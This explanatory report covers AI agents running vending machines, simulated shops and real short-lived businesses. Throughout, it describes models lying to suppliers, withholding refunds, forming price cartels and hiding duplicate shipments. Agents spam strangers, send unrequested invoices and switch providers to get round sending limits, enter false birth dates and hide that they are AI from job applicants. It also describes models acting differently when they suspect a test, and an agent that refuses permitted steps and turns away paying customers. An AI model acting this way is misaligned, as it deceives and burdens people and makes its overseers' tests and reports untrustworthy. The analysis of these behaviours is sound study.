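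It is impossible to say how much the procedure contributed to profits. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results, with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Between those dates the models, tools, prompts and division of labour all changed, and Anthropic says it kept adjusting the design throughout. The customers' behaviour changed too, as employees began to tire of pressing for deals. The newsroom trial suggests that this fatigue mattered a good deal, because new customers overturned the second version within about two weeks.

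Anthropic and Andon also expanded the business while they were adding procedures and approvals. Employees elsewhere felt left out, so Claudius got machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. Anthropic joked that the shop might not be ready for international expansion, since it couldn't yet reliably profit from its most popular items. The new sites gave the same agents more stock, more customers and more chances to make a bad promise, though they didn't loosen any particular limit.

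By June 2026 the founders were telling Latent Space that most AI labs had a machine and that newer models rarely quoted prices that were too low. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said the original shop had done so well within six months that it became "a bit boring". When about 25 Fortune journalists tested a newer Andon agent, Vendo, it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, the sort of trick that had worked on Seymour Cash. It also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. But it struggled with the volume of orders, losing track of them, recording some purchases it hadn't made, and buying everything the night before the event.

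The agents in the vending business could by then buy from Amazon themselves. In one recent case, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to make a purchase because Seymour Cash would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through. Under the old arrangement, the order would have waited for a person to place it.

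## A simulated vending business told to maximize its bank balance

Andon Labs had adapted the office shop from a simulation, and it later used lessons from its real machines to write a harder one. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. The customers and the money aren't real, but Andon has given more than sixty models the same job and compared how much they earned and by what methods. Nobody could make that comparison with a single office shop whose customers played pranks on it.

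### One year, $500 and no rules about means

The model plays Charles Paxton, an AI agent working for a company called Vendings and Stuff. It starts with $500, searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and moves deliveries from a storeroom to the vending machine. Its sales depend on its prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

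Andon made the suppliers difficult on purpose. Some quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and deliver another, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. In a multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon scores each one separately.

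The agent's primary goal in the prompt is to maximize its profits and bank balance over the year, and it will be "judged solely" on the final balance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, quotes another line, under which the agent has full agency and is expected "to do what it takes to maximize profits". One sentence in the prompt, about generating profits by stocking popular products, also appeared in the prompt for Claudius in Anthropic's office.

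The time limit is firm, since the simulation stops after a year whatever the agent is doing. The money limit is looser, because the agent starts with $500 but can also spend whatever it earns. In one run, a model sent a supplier more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership", over eighteen times its opening balance. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are allowed, and the simulation does little to restrict them. The Arena has a channel for complaints to management, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every email to it received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

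Andon wrote the instruction this way so that agents would "know exactly what to optimize for", and a single number makes it easy to rank models. But this scoring rewards honesty only when it brings in money.

### From an unpaid refund to a cartel

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018, beating the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro, which had made $5,478. Andon told Anthropic that the model was highly motivated to win and took more concerning actions than earlier models. In one case, it promised a customer named Bonnie a $3.50 refund but didn't send it. In its written reasoning, it went back and forth between paying her, falsely claiming that the payment was on its way, and ignoring her until she gave up. It leaned towards not paying, since "every dollar matters". Anthropic notes that each action used up a significant amount of simulated time, so the model was right that even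 answering her would leave less time for the business.

Opus 4.6 also played in the Arena, against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Inc. reports that it organized a price cartel, proposing $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water "to avoid a race to the bottom". It celebrated when the price of water reached $3. According to Futurism, it sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied having done so months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

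Opus 4.8 behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) describes price-fixing but none of the deception found in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The price-fixing was still blatant, and in one game the model agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they stopped charging the agreed prices. It earned much less than earlier Opus models.

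Two weeks later Andon tested Claude Fable 5, which went back towards the older behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Fable 5 made a false claim to a supplier about a lower competing quote, and planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon's other, internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that coordinated prices was also more than twice as high.

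Claude Opus 5 raised the Claude record to $11,182 that summer. It proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 truces with other agents, while the GPT model in the comparison broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. Keeping a truce over prices hurts customers, so breaking one may well lower the prices they pay, even though it is bad faith towards a rival.

By September the most common form of misconduct was lying to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly lied by this standard. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were roughly what its previous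 distributor had charged. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

Opus 5.5 did stop colluding, however. It considered cartels about thirty times and rejected them every time. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Under any standing instruction, an agent that writes its own notes can turn one dishonest decision into a routine by recording it as policy.

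Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, lists Fable 5.2's balance as $9,628 and puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484. Andon's averages for solo runs appear below, beside the conduct it reported.

| Model, in rough order of testing | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Cartel, lies to suppliers and customers |
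| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below earlier Opus models | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Frequent cartels, a false quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Cartels, invented bids, broken truces, almost no refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lies to suppliers, keeps unpaid goods |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lies to suppliers and rivals, refuses most refunds |
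| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lies to suppliers, refuses refunds, rejects cartels |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Suspects tests, trades cautiously |

The two right-hand columns don't always describe the same experiment. A model running the only machine has no competitor to fix prices with, so all the cartels and truces come from the Arena or from Andon's other simulations. TechRepublic mixes up the solo and competitive experiments when it attributes Opus 5's $11,182 to competitive play, since Andon lists that figure among the solo results.

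### What the instruction explains

An instruction to do what it takes, combined with a score based only on money, seems an obvious cause of this behavior. Anthropic called the phrases "unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimization", though it wasn't certain what role they played. It warned developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to maximize a narrow measure of success, which implies that the same words can affect models differently.

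An instruction to maximize a bank balance isn't enough to produce lies and cartels. Three models in Andon's benchmark had that goal and behaved better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, turned down collusion and wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. GPT-5.5's quotes to suppliers were accurate, and GPT-6 Astra never lied. Claudius also erred towards generosity, although it ran on an older model, faced real customers and had a milder prompt.

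It is harder to say whether the maximizing language is necessary. The cleanest test would give one model the same business under three prompts. The first would keep the current wording, the second would ask only for a well-run and profitable machine, and the third would add that the agent must not lie, fix prices or withhold refunds it owes. With enough runs of each, comparing misconduct under the first two would measure the effect of the wording, and the third would show how much a written prohibition helps. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 can't do this, because both models are given the same task.

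TechRepublic points to some evidence about explicit prohibitions from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems. When researchers clearly told the models not to coerce, the worst escalation fell in every model tested, so a sentence banning false quotes could plausibly reduce them. But coercion is a different kind of misconduct from false quotes, and adding a ban isn't the same as removing a demand for maximum profit. Agents in the office shop also kept giving discounts after Andon had told them not to.

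Another argument is that the prompt gives the model permission to bluff rather than corrupting it. People bluff in negotiations, and a poker player who misrepresents her hand isn't a liar in any way that matters, since everyone at the table has accepted the rules. On this view, Andon set up a game in which only money counted, then complained when the models pursued it. An operator might even want a model that can play a ruthless shopkeeper on request.

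It is a fair point about bluffing but a weak one about the rest.

 

Unlike the poker players, Bonnie and the wholesalers in the scenario have not agreed to be deceived. A human manager told to do what it takes to raise profits would also not normally conclude that she could fix prices, which is a crime in the United States. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products between machines. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

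Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to make it. If the model had taken its instructions as permission to do anything, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily an act could be detected than on how much harm it does. Quiet collusion and a false quote are harder to spot than a fraudulent insurance claim.

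The lack of consequences may matter as much as the prompt's wording. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort, since there was no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 once turned down a cartel because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon found that the model generally seemed to decline unethical actions because of the possible consequences. A gentler prompt wouldn't change those incentives, but some would be easy to change in software. For instance, the simulation could pay valid refunds straight from the agent's account, just as it could charge the daily fee. False quotes are harder to stop, but a separate program could compare the prices in outgoing emails with the invoices and hold back any email that didn't match.

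### The price of restraint

Most of the failures that Andon describes in its post on Opus 4.8 have little to do with honesty, though the post's title pairs better alignment with worse performance and the results seem to show that honesty reduces profit. The model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price after sales had stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in each run.

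Andon then repeated the test with Opus 4.8's reasoning effort lowered from "Max" to "High", and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. It probably did better because it forgot less. At "Max", it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so its context window filled sooner and the software had to compress older material into summaries more than twice as often. The resulting loss of information seems to have cost it a good deal of money.

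Poor negotiation is the only one of these failures that honesty could have contributed to. Opus 4.7, which Andon had found deceptive, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Lying can work on these suppliers, since Opus 5.5's false soda quote cut the price by 26%, from $1.35 to $1.00. But Andon attributes the best models' low costs to persistent bargaining or to finding better suppliers, and an honest agent can do both.

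Refunds cost much less. Across six Arena games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If the $655 covers the same six games, it comes to about $109 a game, or about 1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's average balance of $9,619 in year-long solo runs.

Cartels are more complicated, because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose two machines each buy cans at $1.00 and agree to sell them at $2.50, and ten customers split evenly between them. Each machine makes

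$$5\times(2.50-1.00)=\$7.50.$$

If one of them quietly drops its price to $2.40 and takes all ten customers, it makes

$$10\times(2.40-1.00)=\$14.00$$

and its partner makes nothing. A cartel is therefore profitable while it lasts, but each member can gain by cheating, and so can a third machine that never joined. This may help explain why truces broke so often and why proposing cartels didn't bring Fable 5 success. It finished behind both GPT-5.5, which never colluded in those games, and Opus 4.8. In September GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games without any collusion, averaging $10,530 against about $8,000 for each of the others.

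Giving up cartels doesn't explain the fall in earnings from Opus 5's $11,182 to Opus 5.5's $9,235, because both figures come from solo runs, where there were no cartels. Opus 5.5 also still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The difference of $1,947 is smaller than the $2,094 margin that Andon reports for Opus 5's average, which is based on only a handful of runs.

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a model can show restraint and still earn well. According to Andon, it never lied, and it earned more than every model in the table with a record of misconduct, including GPT-6 Sol. It earned about $1,087 more than Sol in simulated money, but each Astra run cost $706 more in real fees, so a customer who cared only about the net result would have little reason to prefer either model.

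Astra's record shows that a skilled model can beat dishonest ones without lying, but Astra might earn even more if it lied. If a false quote can take a quarter off the price of a soda, lying remains tempting for the agent and for an owner who looks only at the balance. To measure the cost of restraint, Andon would need to vary the conduct it allows while keeping the model the same, because differences in skill between models would hide a cost of even a few thousand dollars.

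### Models that suspect a test

The main objection to all these results is that the models often realize they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 similarly noted that the simulation allowed competitors to send messages and coordinate prices. Lying to a simulated customer harms nobody, and a model that does it might still treat a real customer well.

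Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes stayed out of a cartel because it wondered what punishment Andon might have programmed for collusion. In other runs, the same belief that none of this was real led it to collude. So the objection doesn't simply imply that real conduct would be better, because a model that behaves well when it expects an examiner may behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

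Fable 5.2 showed the most suspicion. It recalled the paper describing the benchmark, including that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as tests. 新智元 points out that these guesses were partly right, since Andon's public description of the benchmark mentions bankrupt suppliers and costly refunds.

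The suspicion may have cost Fable 5.2 money. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon thought its reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result, and the model also had trouble keeping track of things. Still, its $9,628 balance reflects both its business skill and its guesses about the examiner, and nobody can tell from the balance alone how much each contributed.

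Researchers can't solve the problem by keeping only the vending runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, because it may have noticed the test without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined an early version of Opus 4.6 for signs that it would sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. Yet when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. Anthropic concluded that the model was good at recognizing tests but not consistently open about it.

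The objection makes the simulation weaker evidence of how often an agent would lie to a real supplier. It does less to excuse the conduct, because a model that lies whenever it believes the other side is fake will deceive real people whenever it is wrong, and real businesses can look staged. If Claudius had realized that the wholesaler in Anthropic's office was fake and concluded that the customers were fake too, it might have cheated real people. Trials with real money remove some of the doubt, though a model that has read about Andon's experiments may still suspect a test.

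## Real businesses started from a one-line instruction

In 2026 two companies gave AI agents real bank accounts and let them deal with people who hadn't signed up for an experiment. Bottleneck Labs, which publishes trials of AI agents, ran two trials with no stated rules of conduct, and Andon Labs ran a third with several rules. None of the 23 businesses made a profit, but strangers had far more to complain about in Bottleneck's trials than in Andon's.

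### A day to grow an app

In July, Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a simple iPhone app, GutCheck, that was already in the App Store, with the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." According to the lab's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours, $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual card, an email address, a Mac with administrator rights and unlimited use of the model.

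The agent made several legitimate changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It couldn't get past the sign-up and posting pages on Reddit and Product Hunt, where developers often announce new apps, and login errors kept it from buying much advertising from Apple or Meta. It then found a service that supplies app testers and set up a campaign of 50 testers for $99.50, with an incentive for them to pay for GutCheck, in effect paying people to become customers.

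The agent also sent a lot of email to people who had signed up to try early versions of the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and ended by making the app free. It was more considerate toward the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, asking him whether it could mention GutCheck on the group's forum. He agreed, and when a bot detector blocked the post, he put it up himself at the agent's request.

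The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and revenue was zero. The balance fell by $99.50, the amount spent on testers. Bottleneck's headline gives a loss of $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model, as the company's total losses for its second trial did.

Daily News' brief summary, *GPT 5.6 Sol Fails to Autonomously Run a Business in 24-Hour Experiment*, mentions critics who argued that the deadline and the pressure for quick growth forced the agent into spam and deception. "Forced" is too strong, since the agent could have kept improving the app. But a day is very little time to find customers honestly, especially for a program that most websites try to block.

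### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

After the first trial, Bottleneck wrote that giving the agent email "might have been a mistake", and that it wasn't impressed enough to let the agent run for longer than 24 hours. In the next trial, in August, it gave email addresses to seven agents and let them run for 72 hours. Each agent had $300, slightly less than the first agent's limit, which that agent had come nowhere near reaching.

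In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent ran on a different model and received the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." None had a business to start with. Each had its own computer, a bank account, an account with the payment company Stripe, and browsing tools that could get past the puzzles websites use to detect bots.

Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that reviewed the code of public software projects. It wrote some free reports and emailed them to the projects' owners. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription from a second provider and sent another 113 messages before that provider blocked it too. It then turned to Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice. Qwen sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each for work they hadn't ordered and it hadn't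 done. The invoices totaled $12,350, about 41 times its starting balance.

The agent considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive. It reasoned that the recipients had already received a free report, and called the invoice "a legitimate sales action".

Grok 4.5 chose to sell rewritten CVs. It took about 780 email addresses from Hacker News threads where people advertise that they are looking for work, including 373 from one thread, and sent the job seekers repeated offers. One of them started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting about three of these emails a day. When Grok ran into sending limits, it also sent Stripe invoices billing strangers $81, which brought the trial's total to $12,431.

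Other agents were less aggressive. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the July trial, sent 20 messages offering to repair companies' web pages, got no reply and tried another approach. Almost every agent spent most of the 72 hours paused, having told its own software to wait before prompting it again. Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

Bottleneck's software recorded every message and action, but the company says it halted Qwen's run when it saw people writing in about the spam. It also stopped Grok's run, voided all the invoices and disabled the accounts. The warning therefore came from people who had received the emails and had never agreed to take part. The record of the agents' actions was useful for explaining the harm afterwards.

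The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their sites. They had no customers, and their only income was $5 that Grok paid itself. They spent about $360 of their $2,100. The trial's largest expense, about $2,800 for running the models, didn't come out of the agents' accounts, so the spending limit didn't cover it.

### Fifteen businesses with rules

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business. The businesses ran for 77 hours on Pion, Andon's platform for companies run by AI agents.

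Andon gave every business a bank account, a debit card, Stripe, a browser, web hosting and email, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The agents could start subagents to share the work. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Andon banned cold outreach, which means contacting people who haven't shown any interest.

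Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $697.91, mostly from reports that builders need for energy permits and from same-day funeral programmes. It still lost an average of $203 per business because it advertised heavily. The funeral business made two sales and lost $503, more than any other business in the trial. Every sale came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% typically for businesses run by people.

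Neon made one sale, for $128, and lost an average of $256 per business. It finished jobs that the other models passed to a human, partly by being less scrupulous. It twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a birth date on the same kind of form because that would be "a false statement about identity".

Astra came first without selling anything, losing only $89 per business, $65 of it on advertising. It wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a trial that didn't allow any. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

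| | Bottleneck Labs, July | Bottleneck Labs, August | Andon Labs, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GPT-5.6 Sol with an existing app | Seven models, each with a new business | Three models, each with five new businesses |
| Instruction | Grow the business as much as possible, now | Make as much money as possible, starting now | Think up a business and make the most profit |
| Conduct rules | None stated | None stated | No cold outreach, easy refunds, 24-hour delivery, nothing a chatbot could supply |
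| Money | $350 | $300 per agent | $1,000 per business |
| Time | 24 hours | 72 hours, with runs halted after complaints | 77 hours |
| Conduct | Paid testers to buy the app, sent unwanted email | 2,797 emails, $12,431 in unrequested invoices, long idle periods | Two false birth dates, promises of goods not in hand, 21 requests for help |
| Result | Five more users, no revenue | No customers, no revenue from outside | 12 sales, $825.91 in revenue, a loss at all 15 businesses |

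### How much the rules explain

The accounts of Andon's trial mention no unwanted email, and the obvious explanation is that Andon prohibited spam. That rule covers exactly the conduct that caused most of the trouble in August. Andon's agents still had email addresses, so the ban probably depended on the models obeying it. Astra's treatment of the delivery rule also suggests that written rules affected at least one model more strongly than Andon would have liked.

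But neither company ran the same model with and without the rules, and no model appeared in both companies' trials. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol can be "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals", more often than its predecessor was. OpenAI adds that the absolute rates remain low, but those rates come from coding, where tasks usually have an end and involve few strangers.

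The differences within each trial are better evidence, because every model in a trial had the same instruction and rules. In August GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages and changed course, while Grok wrote to hundreds of job seekers. In December two models reacted in opposite ways to a birth-date field that none of Andon's listed rules covered. The choice of model clearly affects what an agent does, most of all in situations the rules don't cover.

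I would give the tools nearly as much weight.

Andon's agents could buy Google ads, which brought in all of their sales. The July agent turned to email after bot detectors and login errors kept it out of the usual places to promote an app, and in August the seven agents' paid ads were shown only 76 times in total. An agent with a working advertising account has less reason to write to strangers, regardless of its rules, so Andon may have prevented some spam by letting its agents advertise.

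The samples are also tiny. Bottleneck ran each model once per trial. Andon ran each model five times, over three days in the run-up to Christmas, when people are more likely to buy from a Santa business. With 12 sales in total, a couple of extra customers could have changed how successful any of these businesses appeared.

Both companies stand to gain from how people read their results. Bottleneck put its most alarming figures in its headlines and invited readers to sign up for news of the next experiment, though it also published full records of the August runs for others to check. Andon held its trial on its own platform for AI-run businesses and concluded that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close, which could help promote the platform. Andon's published losses leave out the cost of running the models, which in Bottleneck's August trial was nearly eight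 times what the agents spent from their accounts.

### Harm that costs the agent nothing

The spending limits capped payments from the agents' accounts but not the cost of running the models. The July agent spent 28% of its balance, and the August agents together spent 17% of theirs. A lower limit would have made little difference to the emails.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If an agent has a budget $B$ and an action costs $p$, it can take that action at most

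$$n=\frac{B}{p}$$

times. Suppose an advertising click costs 50 cents. Then $300 buys 600 clicks, and the budget is a real limit on how many people the agent can reach that way. If an email costs a hundredth of a cent, the same $300 pays for three million. The cost falls on the recipients instead. If each of the 2,797 August emails took half a minute to read and delete, they used up about 23 hours of other people's time, and an unexpected bill for $599 can cause more worry than that.

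Agents with far less money have sent unwanted email too. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier (2026) published a message from a self-described AI agent that had $4.75, a metered allowance of computing and 24 hours to turn its money into $10. Its operator had told it not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or get round identity checks, and not to claim to be human when someone sincerely asked. The agent said it kept to these three rules, none of which covered how many strangers it could write to. It set up a mail server without buying a domain name or giving a phone number, and receiving systems accepted six of its seven messages.

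This also happens outside experiments. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that agents from the startup iLands emailed its author half a dozen times in two days, offering to do his research for him. They wanted money for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands agents that do useless tasks and then beg for money. A small budget may even encourage spam from an agent that has to pay for its own computing, since email is one of the few things it can still afford.

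The email providers' sending limits were closer to what Bottleneck needed. They were enforced, counted messages instead of dollars, and stopped Qwen twice. But each provider could only count its own messages, so Qwen moved to the next provider and then to Stripe. Bottleneck could have kept a single count of new people contacted, across email, invoices and any other channel, and stopped the agent at 20. It could also have held every first message to a stranger until a person approved it, much as Andon's staff reviewed outgoing email for the vending machines. Either measure would have been awkward to build around a fully unlocked computer, where an agent can open accounts the owner doesn't know about, so limiting whom an agent contacts partly means limiting its tools.

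### Making the most money by doing almost nothing

Astra's first place raises the opposite problem. Faisal quotes Andon as explaining that the model won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon's caveat that the model reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

The pessimism was justified. All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that left its $5,000 untouched would have beaten every competitor, including Astra. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. They got back 41 cents for each dollar spent, and at that rate selling more would have increased the loss.

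Arbital describes open-ended goals on the assumption that more effort always brings more success. Astra in effect judged that more effort would bring less success. An agent that believes this has a reason to stop when told to make the most profit, even though the instruction has no end point. Minsky's chess program and Astra's idle shops could result from the same kind of goal, combined with different estimates of whether the next action is worth taking.

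The 77-hour cut-off made stopping look better than it would to most business owners. New companies usually spend money on a website and on finding out which advertisements work, then hope to earn it back over months. Fable's permit business made four sales and lost $134. With another few weeks it might have recovered that or lost a good deal more, but three days was too short to tell. In December, GPT-6 Astra's successor had to find customers before it could sell anything, whereas Astra had earned well in Andon Labs' vending simulation with a machine already in place and simulated customers who came to it.

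An owner might welcome a cautious agent that asks before it signs contracts, but she can't treat its idleness as a limit, because that idleness depends on the agent's forecast. If advertising gets cheaper or the agent thinks of a free way to reach people, the same instruction requires it to start again. Mostly idle agents can also do damage in short bursts, as the August group did when it sent 2,797 emails despite being inactive for most of the trial.

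She would also be paying for an agent that sells nothing. Some of Astra's 21 requests for help might have led to a sale if a person had answered them, but she hoped to avoid that work. It would be easier to tell the agent to stop asking and accept the terms of service itself, or to switch to a model like Neon that gets through the forms.

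## A shop and a café run by AI with no end date

In April 2026, before its 77-hour trial, Andon opened two businesses with no set end date, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Late in the year, both were still open and losing money.

The AI agents running Andon Market, a shop, and Andon Café both have goals with no end point. For Andon Market, the company signed a three-year lease in the upscale district of Cow Hollow. An agent called Luna received a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Its task was to set up a shop there and run it profitably, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Café got about $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists Mona's instructions: run a profitable café, be friendly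 and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself.

### What the agents decided

Luna designed the shop's brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Customers have to order from Luna by phone even when a clerk is at the counter. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who asked Luna for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and was told the shop didn't sell lollipops.

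In Stockholm, Mona arranged the electricity and internet, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Euronews (2026) reports that it also designed the menu.

Both agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. Luna did not tell some candidates it was an AI because it thought doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon's launch post.

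Luna had less freedom than Andon's publicity suggests. The company wrote, in a passage quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that it let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space, and that the shop has human staff because Luna knew it needed them. But NBC News reports that Andon's first instructions told Luna to hire someone to run the shop day to day. Andon's staff also opened Luna's bank and email accounts and still approve significant purchases. Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, called this "full financial autonomy" with a cap of about $100,000. It sounds more like the autonomy of a branch manager, who can make many decisions but needs approval for large purchases.

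### Months of work with a short memory

Luna forgot to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf visible to customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

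Some of these mistakes come from poor judgment, but others come from running for a long time. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it bought too much bread or missed the order. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon, suspected that the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, Mona "completely forgets" having placed it, which would not happen to an agent that drafts a single order.

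In its worst memory lapse, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. One part-time employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna kept giving him warnings and arranging extra training. Andon eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether he was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in August.

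This was closer to Andon firing the man after consulting Luna than to what Andon announced, the first known case of an AI boss firing a human. People at Andon raised the matter and kept pursuing it after Luna's first answer, which is much more than the "rubber stamp" role the SFGate reporter complained about. Their review was also a weak protection for the employee, because a second opinion guards against a hasty manager, and here the manager was slow and the reviewers had started the process. Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the man much sooner.

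In August, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, shows a screen in the shop that lists its model as Claude Fable 5.2. The remaining staff still have the same employer and a manager called Luna, but it runs on a different model from the one that hired them. Andon's own vending tests found large differences in conduct between Claude models, so an upgrade may change how the staff are managed.

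### Who signed for what

Luna doesn't own Andon Market, although it told Sherwood News that it owns and operates the shop and has a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs. Andon Labs is the tenant and the workers' formal employer. It guarantees their pay, and they have the same legal protections as any other employees. In its launch post, quoted in Fortune (2026), the company wrote that "for now" nobody's livelihood depends solely on an AI's decisions.

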